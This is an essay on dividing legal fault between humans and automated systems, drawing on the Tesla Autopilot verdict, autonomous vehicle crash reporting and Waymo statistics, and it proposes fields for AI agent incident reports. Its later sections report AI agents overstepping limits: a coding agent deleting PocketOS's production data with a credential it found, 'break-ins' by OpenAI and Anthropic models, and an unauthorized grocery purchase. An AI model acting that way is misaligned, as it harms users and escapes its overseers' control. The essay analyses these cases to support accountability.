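In Li's case, the California court worried that jurors would struggle to evaluate someone absent from the trial, and that their finding would not bind a later court. If one jury assigns 25 percent of the fault to the operator and a second jury, hearing the claim against the operator, assigns only 5 percent, the cyclist loses $200,000 between the two trials.

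### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV, and Benavides Leon died.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safety features: geofencing to stop McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the company had made drivers inattentive by exaggerating what Autopilot could do. Marquette Law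 School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video claiming that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

Tesla answered that McGee alone was to blame. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver assistance, and Tesla had warned drivers to stay attentive. The Chamber adds that the plaintiffs identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane could have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions. Uber's engineers had feared similarly violent braking.

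The argument about other cars is weaker than it looks because Florida law requires jurors to judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge available when the company made the product, and a feature can be technically possible before any competitor sells it. The Chamber also objects, correctly, that Tesla could have reduced its liability by leaving out Autopilot altogether. But if Autopilot made drivers less attentive, it required safeguards that an ordinary car doesn't need.

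In August 2025, the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* reports that the jury awarded $59 million to Benavides's parents and $70 million to Angulo before any reduction for McGee's fault. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla owed 33 percent of each amount, or about $19.5 million and $23.1 million, for a total of about $42.6 million. The plaintiffs could not collect McGee's share, about $86.4 million, from Tesla, as they could have under joint and several liability.

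### Punitive damages and the appeal

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a claimant. Because these damages concern Tesla's own conduct, the jury's finding that McGee was also at fault did not automatically reduce them. To award them, jurors had to find that Tesla was guilty of intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. The judge told them to consider what Tesla knew, how bad its conduct was and how much it could pay without being financially destroyed. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, defends the award as tiny compared with Tesla's value of about $1 trillion. The award was about 0.02 percent of that value, though the firm misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.0002 percent.

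Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). After the verdict, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

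Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July, several business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

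In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the foundation argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can be grossly negligent even if someone else is more to blame for the crash. A better argument for Tesla is that a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, in 2025. That court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met every industry and regulatory standard, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions unless they have good reason to think the state's highest court would disagree. The plaintiffs therefore need to persuade the Eleventh Circuit that *Banner* was wrong or that the evidence against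 Tesla was stronger in this case.

Even if the court allows punitive damages, Tesla's 33 percent share of fault may limit them. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber would apply it to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which allows only $127.71 million. It cites a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive damages with the compensation left after a 50 percent reduction for fault. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees with the Chamber, Tesla's total bill would fall from about $243 million to about $170 million. Each percentage point of Tesla's fault would then add $1.29 million in compensatory damages and raise the cap on punitive damages by $3.87 million.

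The Chamber also argues that the award is unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court has suggested that when compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages should perhaps not exceed them. The $200 million in punitive damages is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but about one and a half times the full amount, so this argument too depends partly on which figure the court uses.

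### The same percentages for an injured driver

Benavides's and Angulo's own conduct did not reduce the damages. But Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that most states would award such a driver nothing if fault were divided in these percentages.

Suppose McGee had been badly hurt and had sued Tesla for losses of $10 million, and a jury had again assigned 67 percent of the fault to him and 33 percent to Tesla. Under the pure form, which Florida still used when the crash happened, he would have received $3.3 million. Under either modified form, one of which Florida has since adopted, he would have received nothing.

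Tesla's design and McGee's carelessness would be the same in both cases. The bars therefore give companies less reason to fix defects that mostly hurt careless users than those that hurt bystanders. This is a particular problem with coding agents, because the user is often the victim. If a freelance engineer switches off the permission checks and a jury finds the engineer 55 percent at fault for the loss of a database, the agent's developer pays nothing in most states, despite being 45 percent at fault.

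### Objections to the percentages

Edelman, a professor of mathematics and law, objects that nobody tells jurors what to measure. In one example, a smoker gets lung cancer after renting a home from an owner who removed asbestos carelessly. Jurors could measure the owner's negligence by the money saved on the work and the smoker's by the number of packs a day, but they have no way to convert dollars into packs.

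Even measuring both parties' care in the same unit may not settle how to divide the fault. Suppose a customer should have spent 10 hours reviewing an agent's plan but spent only 5, while the developer should have spent 1,000 hours testing the agent but spent 900. In absolute terms, the developer fell short by 100 hours and the customer by 5, so the developer would bear 95 percent of the fault. In relative terms, the customer skipped half of the required work and the developer a tenth, so the customer would bear 83 percent. Edelman recommends comparing absolute shortfalls when one party's care can replace the other's, and relative shortfalls when each party's care amplifies the effect of the other's. That would make the percentages less arbitrary, but jurors would still have to agree on how many hours of review and testing were reasonable.

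The California court admitted that choosing a percentage can be perplexing and that jurors might be tempted to average their guesses, but it thought guidelines and more detailed verdict forms would help. A simpler reply is that contributory negligence also divides the loss, only more crudely. Suppose the cyclist's fair share is 40 percent and the jury mistakenly says 55. Under the pure form, the mistake costs the cyclist $150,000. Contributory negligence would cost the cyclist $600,000 even if the jury made no mistake. Under a modified form, though, the 15-point mistake also costs $600,000. Rough percentages are tolerable if small errors have small consequences, which is a good reason to prefer the pure form.

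Another objection is that jurors in product cases have to compare unlike things, such as a driver's carelessness and a car's design. A company can be strictly liable for a defect without having been careless, so there may be no negligence to compare with the driver's. The Supreme Court of California decided in *Daly v. General Motors* that courts should apply comparative negligence to strict liability cases anyway. Florida's statute also covers these cases.

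Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines whether courts could instead compare the importance of causes. Rerunning an AI agent could provide some of the evidence, but reruns alone can't produce a split like 67% and 33% when the harm required both the agent's and the human's contributions.

Jurors may also be biased. The Chamber worries that they will treat a safety feature as an obvious requirement because it has become common since the company designed its product. This danger is greater with AI agents because their safeguards can change within months. Lawyers on both sides should show the jury which safeguards were available at the time. Experiments on blame suggest that jurors may also err in the other direction, by blaming a machine less when a human was supposed to be watching it.

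Since an agent cannot pay, giving it a share of the fault on the verdict form would reduce what the victim can collect. Suppose the jury in the cyclist's case assigned 30 percent of the fault to the agent and 5 percent to the company. Under several liability, the company would owe $50,000, and nobody would owe the agent's $300,000.

The *Benavides* jury avoided this problem by dividing all of the fault between McGee and Tesla. Anything Autopilot contributed counted toward Tesla's 33 percent. Courts can do the same with AI agents by leaving them off the verdict form and asking whether a company was at fault in its design, testing or choice of permissions. This approach fails when the product was not defective and every company took reasonable care.

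### Strict liability and no-fault compensation

Strict liability for the harm an agent causes would fill that gap and change which agents are worth deploying. Suppose an agent is worth $1.5 million a year to its company and customers but causes $2 million in losses to other people, even if the company takes every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, the company owes nothing for those losses and can profitably keep the agent running, although the agent does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the company would have to improve the agent or withdraw it.

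The Chamber fears that liability on this scale would become an "innovation tax" and keep life-saving products off the market. This fear has some force when a product replaces something more dangerous. A company strictly liable for agent-driven vehicles has to pay for the injuries they cause but receives nothing for those they prevent, even if they prevent more than they cause. The fear is less convincing when an agent mainly saves its owner money and puts other people's property at risk.

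Under strict liability, a jury would still have to decide whether the cyclist was 40 percent at fault. Under both *Daly* and Florida's statute, claimants' own fault reduces their damages in strict liability cases.

Under a no-fault scheme, a fund would pay people who showed that an agent had caused their loss, without deciding whether anyone was careless. Workers' compensation works in roughly this way. Injured employees receive set benefits regardless of fault but usually give up the right to sue their employer. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses such schemes for AI agents, along with ordinary liability and immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Immunity might improve safety, but without a fund, victims would bear the loss.

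No-fault compensation makes the most sense for small losses. In one of Haykel's examples, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs. The reporter had logged the agent into a grocery account but had not authorized it to buy anything, and OpenAI's safeguard against unauthorized purchases had failed. Finding the reporter 30 percent at fault instead of 10 percent would change the compensation by about six dollars, which is too little to justify a legal dispute.

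The cyclist's case is harder. A fund might have to limit its payments to stay solvent, and a seriously injured person could receive much less than $1,000,000. If every company paid the same contribution, none would save money by making its agents safer. The fund could charge more to companies whose agents caused more losses, but it would then have to work out how much of each loss the agent caused, which would bring back much of the dispute the fund was meant to avoid.

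A lawsuit also gives victims a reason to look for evidence. The *Benavides* plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it did not have, and they might not have hired experts to find it if a fund had already paid them. Haykel suggests combining the approaches. For example, a fund could pay small claims quickly and leave larger ones to the courts. If many small claims pointed to the same careless design, the fund could then sue the developer to recover its payments.

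## What autonomous vehicle crash records show about fault

Lawsuits examine a few serious crashes in detail. Learning how automated vehicles usually crash, and how often, also requires records of the crashes that nobody sues over. California has required companies that make or run these vehicles to file such records since 2014. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. road safety agency, has required them since 2021 under its Standing General Order.

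### What companies have to report

The table shows the reporting rules in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
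| A tow truck removes a vehicle | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something |

The deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash, whether from the vehicle's data, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

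The form has fields for the vehicle, the road, what the vehicle hit, the damage, the injuries, any police investigation and a narrative. It has no field for who was at fault, so a report is not an admission of fault. A vehicle can even count as involved without touching anything, if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a crash between other vehicles.

California's rule was similarly broad. Until the state revised it in 2026, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations gave companies testing automated vehicles 10 days to report any harmful collision in which one of their vehicles was "in any manner involved". The reporting form, OL 316, has boxes for whether the vehicle was in autonomous or conventional mode and what each vehicle was doing, and a space for the company's description. The new rules, which take effect in stages, expand collision reporting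 and require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

NHTSA loosened its crash reporting requirements in June 2025. Before then, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day, and they had to report automated driving crashes however slight. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions one report about a vehicle that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The current thresholds exclude many such reports, but also many minor crashes in which another car hit a stationary automated one. Anyone comparing how often automated vehicles were the ones struck before and after June 2025 has to allow for this.

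The order has not changed since. In *Agency Information Collection Activities*, published in May 2026, NHTSA responded to 14 public comments and kept the existing requirements. It acknowledged that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, but said minor collisions were less likely to reveal defects. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### The 30-second rule

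A driver who sees a crash coming will often brake or grab the wheel, which can switch the automation off. In the Tempe crash, for example, the automated system disengaged 0.02 seconds before impact. If only the moment of impact counted, a company could truthfully say a person had been driving. The order therefore treats automation as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. It also counts failed attempts to switch the automation on. NHTSA chose the period to allow for handover time and for confusion about whether the person or the vehicle is in control.

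*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, an NHTSA presentation (Espeland, 2026), shows how much this rule can matter for vehicles with automated driving systems. Of the 65 such light vehicles that crashed in 2021, about 39 percent had the automation off at impact, usually because a safety driver had deliberately switched it off. A rule that counted only crashes with the automation on at impact would have missed all of these. By the first half of 2025, the share with the automation off was about 4 percent, because most of the vehicles no longer had safety drivers.

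But the rule only determines which crashes companies must report, so a crash would still appear in the data if a driver took over 25 seconds beforehand and then ran a red light. Teoh and colleagues excluded 107 of 977 incidents because a person had been driving for longer than a last-moment attempt to avoid the crash would take. They want the form to also show who was in control immediately before impact. That would not settle fault either, because a vehicle can hand over control too late for the driver to avoid the crash.

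California used to make companies report every time a test driver took over from the automation, even as a precaution. The *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles concludes that those reports offered little insight into safety. Under the new rules, a takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a failure that kept the system from driving reliably. This should make the data more useful, but companies can now leave out a takeover by deciding that the system had not failed.

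### Companies write the accounts

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the narrative. These items are especially important for judging fault. In *Benavides*, for instance, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that road. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some companies had redacted the whole text. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

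The wording of an unredacted narrative can also make one party look more responsible. In a report that Espeland quotes, a robotaxi had stopped to let out a passenger, who opened a door as an SUV was passing. The company wrote that the SUV "made contact with the opened rear driver side door". It would be equally accurate to say that the passenger opened the door into the SUV's path.

Some crashes never reach the database because the company doesn't know about them. Ford learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving its BlueCruise driver assistance two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA replied that a company already has to report what it learns from any source, but that doesn't address companies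 that don't look. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may report more crashes simply because its vehicles send it more data.

Some commenters also wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused because this would delay the reports and add to their cost, and because it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints, and investigates some crashes itself. Delay is a good reason not to verify a report before the company files it, but NHTSA could check a random sample afterwards without delaying any filings.

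### Who hit whom

Espeland's review covered 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. A team of analysts classified each crash by type, using the narrative and other reported details such as the damaged area. Of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, 31 percent were rear-end collisions, 21 percent were sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction, and 20 percent were mostly crashes in which a vehicle was backing up. The other vehicle struck the automated one in 94 percent of the sideswipes and 95 percent of the backing crashes. The presentation explicitly makes no claims about safety, and it doesn't assign fault.

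The sideswipes show why an automated vehicle is not necessarily blameless when another vehicle hits it. When no safety driver was present, about a quarter of the sideswiped automated vehicles were picking up passengers, and some of these crashes involved an open door. The records may not show whether the automated vehicle had stopped in a sensible place or warned the passenger about traffic.

Vehicles whose safety driver had deliberately switched off the automation were the striking vehicle in 8 of 24 sideswipes, compared with 8 of 242 for vehicles with no safety driver. People may have driven worse than the automation, or they may have taken over mainly when the vehicle was already in trouble. Investigators would need data from the seconds before each takeover to tell which.

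Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* tried to assign fault using the reports on all 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes | Author's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo | 24 | Mostly or entirely the other driver's fault |
| Another vehicle rear-ended a moving Waymo | 7 | Mostly or entirely the other driver's fault |
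| Another car entered the Waymo's right of way | 4 | Mostly or entirely the other driver's fault |
| A bicycle or car hit a Waymo in an intersection | 2 | Mostly or entirely the other party's fault |
| A passing vehicle sideswiped a Waymo | 3 | Other driver partly at fault; Waymo's software may have contributed |
| A Waymo braked for a cat, and cars behind it collided | 1 | Unclear |
| A Waymo passenger opened a door into a bicycle or scooter | 3 | Not a software failure |
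| A Waymo's wheel came off | 1 | Waymo's fault, but mechanical |

The conclusion that Waymo's software was rarely to blame seems well supported, as far as Waymo's own reports can support it. But a company can be at fault for more than its software. Waymo is also responsible for making sure the wheels don't come off its cars. A cyclist who sued over one of the door crashes claimed that the car had parked illegally and that the passengers received no warning, which Waymo denied. If the cyclist is right, Waymo could be liable even though its software didn't drive the car into anyone.

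### Crash rates

Crash counts are a poor measure of safety without knowing how far the vehicles drove. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that has published detailed figures. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, could therefore compare only Waymo with human drivers.

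The comparison was difficult because Waymo had to report even tiny bumps, while human drivers don't report many of their crashes. The researchers first reduced 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred while a person was driving the Waymo vehicle, along with two that had too little information. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the high cost of the vehicle's sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They judged 159 crashes, or 22 percent, to be worth reporting or possibly worth reporting.

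Waymo vehicles without a human driver had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where there was little data. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less common, partly because about half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside.

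Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, show 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo adjusts for unreported injury crashes among human drivers and for where in each city its vehicles drive. To make its figures comparable with police data, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. If a Waymo stops abruptly and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash may be in NHTSA's records but not in Waymo's crash rate.

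IIHS's study is more independent, and its agreement with Waymo's findings is good evidence that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than people do, but not that other companies' vehicles do. IIHS president David Harkey also warned in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

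### Why a low crash rate does not settle fault

A fleet's crash rate is how often its vehicles crash per mile, and its fault share is how much of the responsibility for those crashes is theirs. Suppose one fleet has 10 crashes per million miles and is at fault in one of them, while another has one crash per million miles and is at fault in it. The first fleet's fault share is 10 percent and the second's is 100 percent, but both are at fault in one crash per million miles. The second fleet may also be better at avoiding crashes that other people's mistakes would cause.

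Teoh and colleagues' figures for rear-end crashes between two vehicles show the same effect.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead, per million miles | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Was hit from behind, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Share of these crashes in which it was hit from behind | 87% | 50% |

Waymo vehicles were the ones hit in 87 percent of their rear-end crashes. The figure for human drivers has to be 50 percent, since each crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. Waymo's share is higher mainly because its vehicles so rarely hit the car ahead. It doesn't show that they brake in ways that surprise other drivers, since other vehicles hit them from behind about 40 percent less often per mile than they hit human-driven vehicles. That difference rests on only 13 crashes and could be due to chance. Waymo's larger data set also shows fewer rear-end crashes causing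 injuries, with 88 where human drivers would have had about 169.

None of this shows who was at fault in a particular crash. Many US courts presume that a driver who hits the car ahead was careless, but the driver can rebut this by showing, for example, that the other car stopped suddenly for no good reason. When the Waymo braked for the cat, the drivers behind may have been following too closely, and the Waymo may have detected the cat too late to brake gently. Waymo's report doesn't contain enough information to establish either.

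Teoh and colleagues recorded separately which vehicle struck the other and which was the main contributor to the crash. In the 53 front-to-rear crashes that people might have reported to the police, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in about 6 percent but possibly or probably the main contributor in 13 percent. So there must have been several crashes in which it did not strike the other vehicle but may still have contributed most.

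Liability claims come closer to measuring fault, because an insurer normally pays other people's claims only if its customer seems legally responsible. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a 2024 study of 25.3 million driverless miles. They found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, both still open. Average human drivers would have produced about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Waymo had an interest in the result, however. Claim counts can also misstate fault, because an insurer may settle a weak claim to avoid a dispute and some victims with a good case may never file.

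### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

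The car pulled over because its software had wrongly detected an impact to its side. An attentive human driver would probably have realized that someone might be under the car and stayed put. The human driver's collision was a but-for cause of everything that followed, but the dragging was a separate failure by the automated car. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured the woman further. A court could hold the human driver partly responsible for those additional injuries too and still assign much of the fault for them to Cruise.

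Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the human driver's collision and the impact with Cruise's own car, but left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian, which Cruise already knew from its own video. Anyone who relied on the reports would have thought that Cruise's car had little chance to avoid the harm. The company tried to show officials the full video the next day, but the connection was poor and employees did not point out the dragging. California's DMV said it later learned of it from another government agency.

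The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, 2023, and Cruise soon halted driverless operations nationwide. It also recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash. The financial penalties came later:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, in June 2024;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024, for the incomplete reports;
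- a criminal fine of $500,000 in November 2024, when Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case as long as Cruise met certain conditions.

These payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had been spending billions of dollars on robotaxis. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The penalties were mainly for what Cruise told officials and didn't divide fault for the woman's injuries. Cruise settled with her separately.

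### Lessons for other AI systems

Developers and deployers of AI agents could use the same kind of fixed reporting triggers, such as deleted live data, unauthorized access to another company's systems, or an unapproved payment. The duty to report should apply when someone alleges that an agent contributed, as it does for vehicles. Otherwise, a company that regards an agent's involvement as a coincidence, as Amazon did after its outage, could decide it has nothing to report.

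The reports would also need a measure of exposure. Agents have no obvious equivalent of miles driven, but companies could count tasks or actions, grouped by what the agent had permission to do, because summarizing a thousand documents creates much less risk than making a thousand changes to a live database. Anthropic's count of break-ins at least had a denominator, the number of test runs it had searched.

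A thirty-second limit would be too short for an AI agent, because a coding agent can write a script on Monday that an engineer runs on Friday. A better rule would count the agent as involved whenever its code, settings or instructions helped produce the harm, however much later. The report would then state separately who approved the work and who carried out the last step. As with vehicles, the agent would stay on the record even if a human took over shortly before the harm, but it would not be presumed at fault.

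Finally, someone outside the company has to compare some of its narratives with the underlying evidence, such as a vehicle's video and sensor data, or an agent's transcript and logs that the agent could not alter. Checking every report would be expensive, but an agency could examine all the serious incidents and a random sample of the rest. It should look particularly at what happened after the first mistake, because an agent that has deleted a database may then overwrite the backups.

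## What a report on an AI agent incident should record

An incident report helps to assign fault only if a reader who was not there can work out what each contributor did, whether it affected the outcome, and whether a careful contributor would have acted differently. The table lists the questions the reader has to answer and the information needed for each.

| Question | Information required |
|---|---|
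| What happened, and in what order? | Every relevant action by the agent and by people, with exact times and time zones, and how other systems responded |
| Who or what decided on each step? | The original instruction, anything the agent passed on to other agents, and every approval |
| Would the harm have happened if one thing had been different? | The exact model and settings, everything the agent had read, and the state of its files and tools |
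| Did each person and company take reasonable care? | What each of them knew, could see and had time to do, and which precautions were available |
| How large was the loss? | The harm, who suffered it, and what anyone did to limit it |

Determining what would have happened otherwise takes the most information. "The agent deleted the database" is enough for counting incidents, but to find out whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the deletion, investigators have to rerun the agent with nearly all the input it had at the time.

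### What to record about the agent

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and list the evidence needed to tell them apart. The fullest evidence is often the most sensitive, so they separate what a report should include from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Kind of information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
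|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Extracts without personal or confidential information | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation | The exact version of the model and system, links to published documentation, and harmless settings such as how random the output is | Training methods and data, test results, changes between versions and, in serious cases, access to the model itself |
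| Tools | What each tool is, its version, what it lets the agent do, and what access requires | What the agent did with the tool, how it got access, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before and after |

Companies need logs from every component because an agent is usually more than a model. Suppose a filter that checks the agent's commands lets a deletion through. The model's log would contain only the bad command, so investigators would need the filter's log to see that one of the developer's safeguards had failed too.

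An incident report meant to help assign fault should record how the agent got access to a tool. The agent may have used a password from its user, a credential from the developer, one it found, or an account it created. Each possibility points to a different person or company, so an investigator who doesn't know which one it was may not know whom to question.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what else a report should contain when an attacker compromises an agent. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues think their description of the agent could also be used for incidents that agents cause without an attacker, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

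The report should also include a record of everything the agent read from its memory or wrote to it. Some agents keep notes between sessions. If an attacker or a careless user gets a false statement into those notes, the agent may act on it weeks later, and the log of that session won't show where the statement came from.

A report should also record the chain of delegation, including whose permissions the agent used at each step. Suppose a manager asks a planning agent to tidy up a customer list, and the planning agent tells a database agent to delete 400 records that belong to real customers. The planning agent made the mistake, but the database agent's log would contain only an instruction to delete and a successful deletion. For the same reason, Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of all messages between agents. Agents can do harm in combination even when each works as its designers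 intended.

They also distinguish the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy the agent had during the incident. A company might describe its agent as asking before every deletion, even though somebody had switched that setting off for the night.

These records can still be hard to interpret. A log may record that a user clicked on part of a web page but not that the click approved a purchase. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap, and it is a particular problem when judging the user.

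### What to record about the people

Both schemes include much less information about people than about agents. Ezell and colleagues mention that users may know which permissions and accounts they gave an agent, and suggest that developers ask for this voluntarily. Pustozerova and colleagues would record who started a task and how much freedom the agent had. Neither scheme records what a supervisor could see or how long the supervisor had to respond. The fields in the next table are therefore derived from the crashes, outages and experiments in the earlier sections, not from either scheme.

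| Field | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Who granted each permission, when, for what purpose, and whether they knew how much it allowed | Amazon blamed its outage on a role with broader permissions than expected |
| The exact text or screen the person approved, and how many requests came before it | Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands less than a third as often after 50 requests as they did early on |
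| When the person could first have noticed the problem, and the last moment at which they could have prevented the harm | Uber's test car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Which warnings appeared, who received them, and what they did next | OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments three days after its agents had caused an outage |
| What the person had been told about the system, in training, documentation or advertising | A Tesla video claimed that the driver was there only for legal reasons |
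| What else the person had to do, and whether they had the authority to stop the system | Uber gave one person the work of two |
| Which safeguards someone had switched off, who did it and why | Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was on |

Software should automatically save the text of each approval request, the time it appeared and the time of the answer, because the next update may change the wording and the engineer may not remember the original.

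Other fields depend on someone's memory, and the report should mark them as recollections. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proposal to have reporters label each date as known, estimated or unknown. Similar labels would be useful for every field, because a blank under "warnings" could mean that no warning appeared, that nobody checked, or that the company preferred not to answer.

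### Filling in the record for PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion of April 24, 2026 is a good test of these fields because two of the companies involved published detailed accounts within days. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, mostly blamed the coding tool Cursor and the cloud provider Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

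| Field | What the two accounts establish | What is missing | Finding this blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in the test environment, until a credential didn't match | Who gave the instruction, and its wording | Whether the agent went beyond what the user had authorized |
| Model and settings | Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 | Cursor's version and configuration | Whether a comparable agent would have done the same |
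| Transcript | The deletion command, and the agent's explanation afterwards | The steps and reasoning before the command | Whether the agent had reason to think the data was live |
| Rules for the agent | Two rules that the agent quoted | The full set | Whether the agent broke a clear rule |
| Access | A token that Crane had created for managing web domains, with access to the whole account | What the screen for creating it looked like, and who left the token in the file | How to split fault between PocketOS and Railway |
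| Approval | Railway asked for no confirmation | Whether someone had let Cursor run commands without asking | Whether anyone at PocketOS gave up a chance to refuse |
| Time to step in | Nine seconds for the deletion | How long the agent had been looking for a credential, and whether anyone was watching | Whether a supervisor could have stopped it earlier |
| Warnings | Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups | Whether anyone at PocketOS had read it | Whether PocketOS knew it needed another backup |
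| Memory and other agents | Nothing | Everything | Whether an earlier session or another agent contributed |
| Loss | More than 30 hours of disruption, with three months of bookings missing until Railway recovered them | The cost to PocketOS and to each customer | The amount of any damages |

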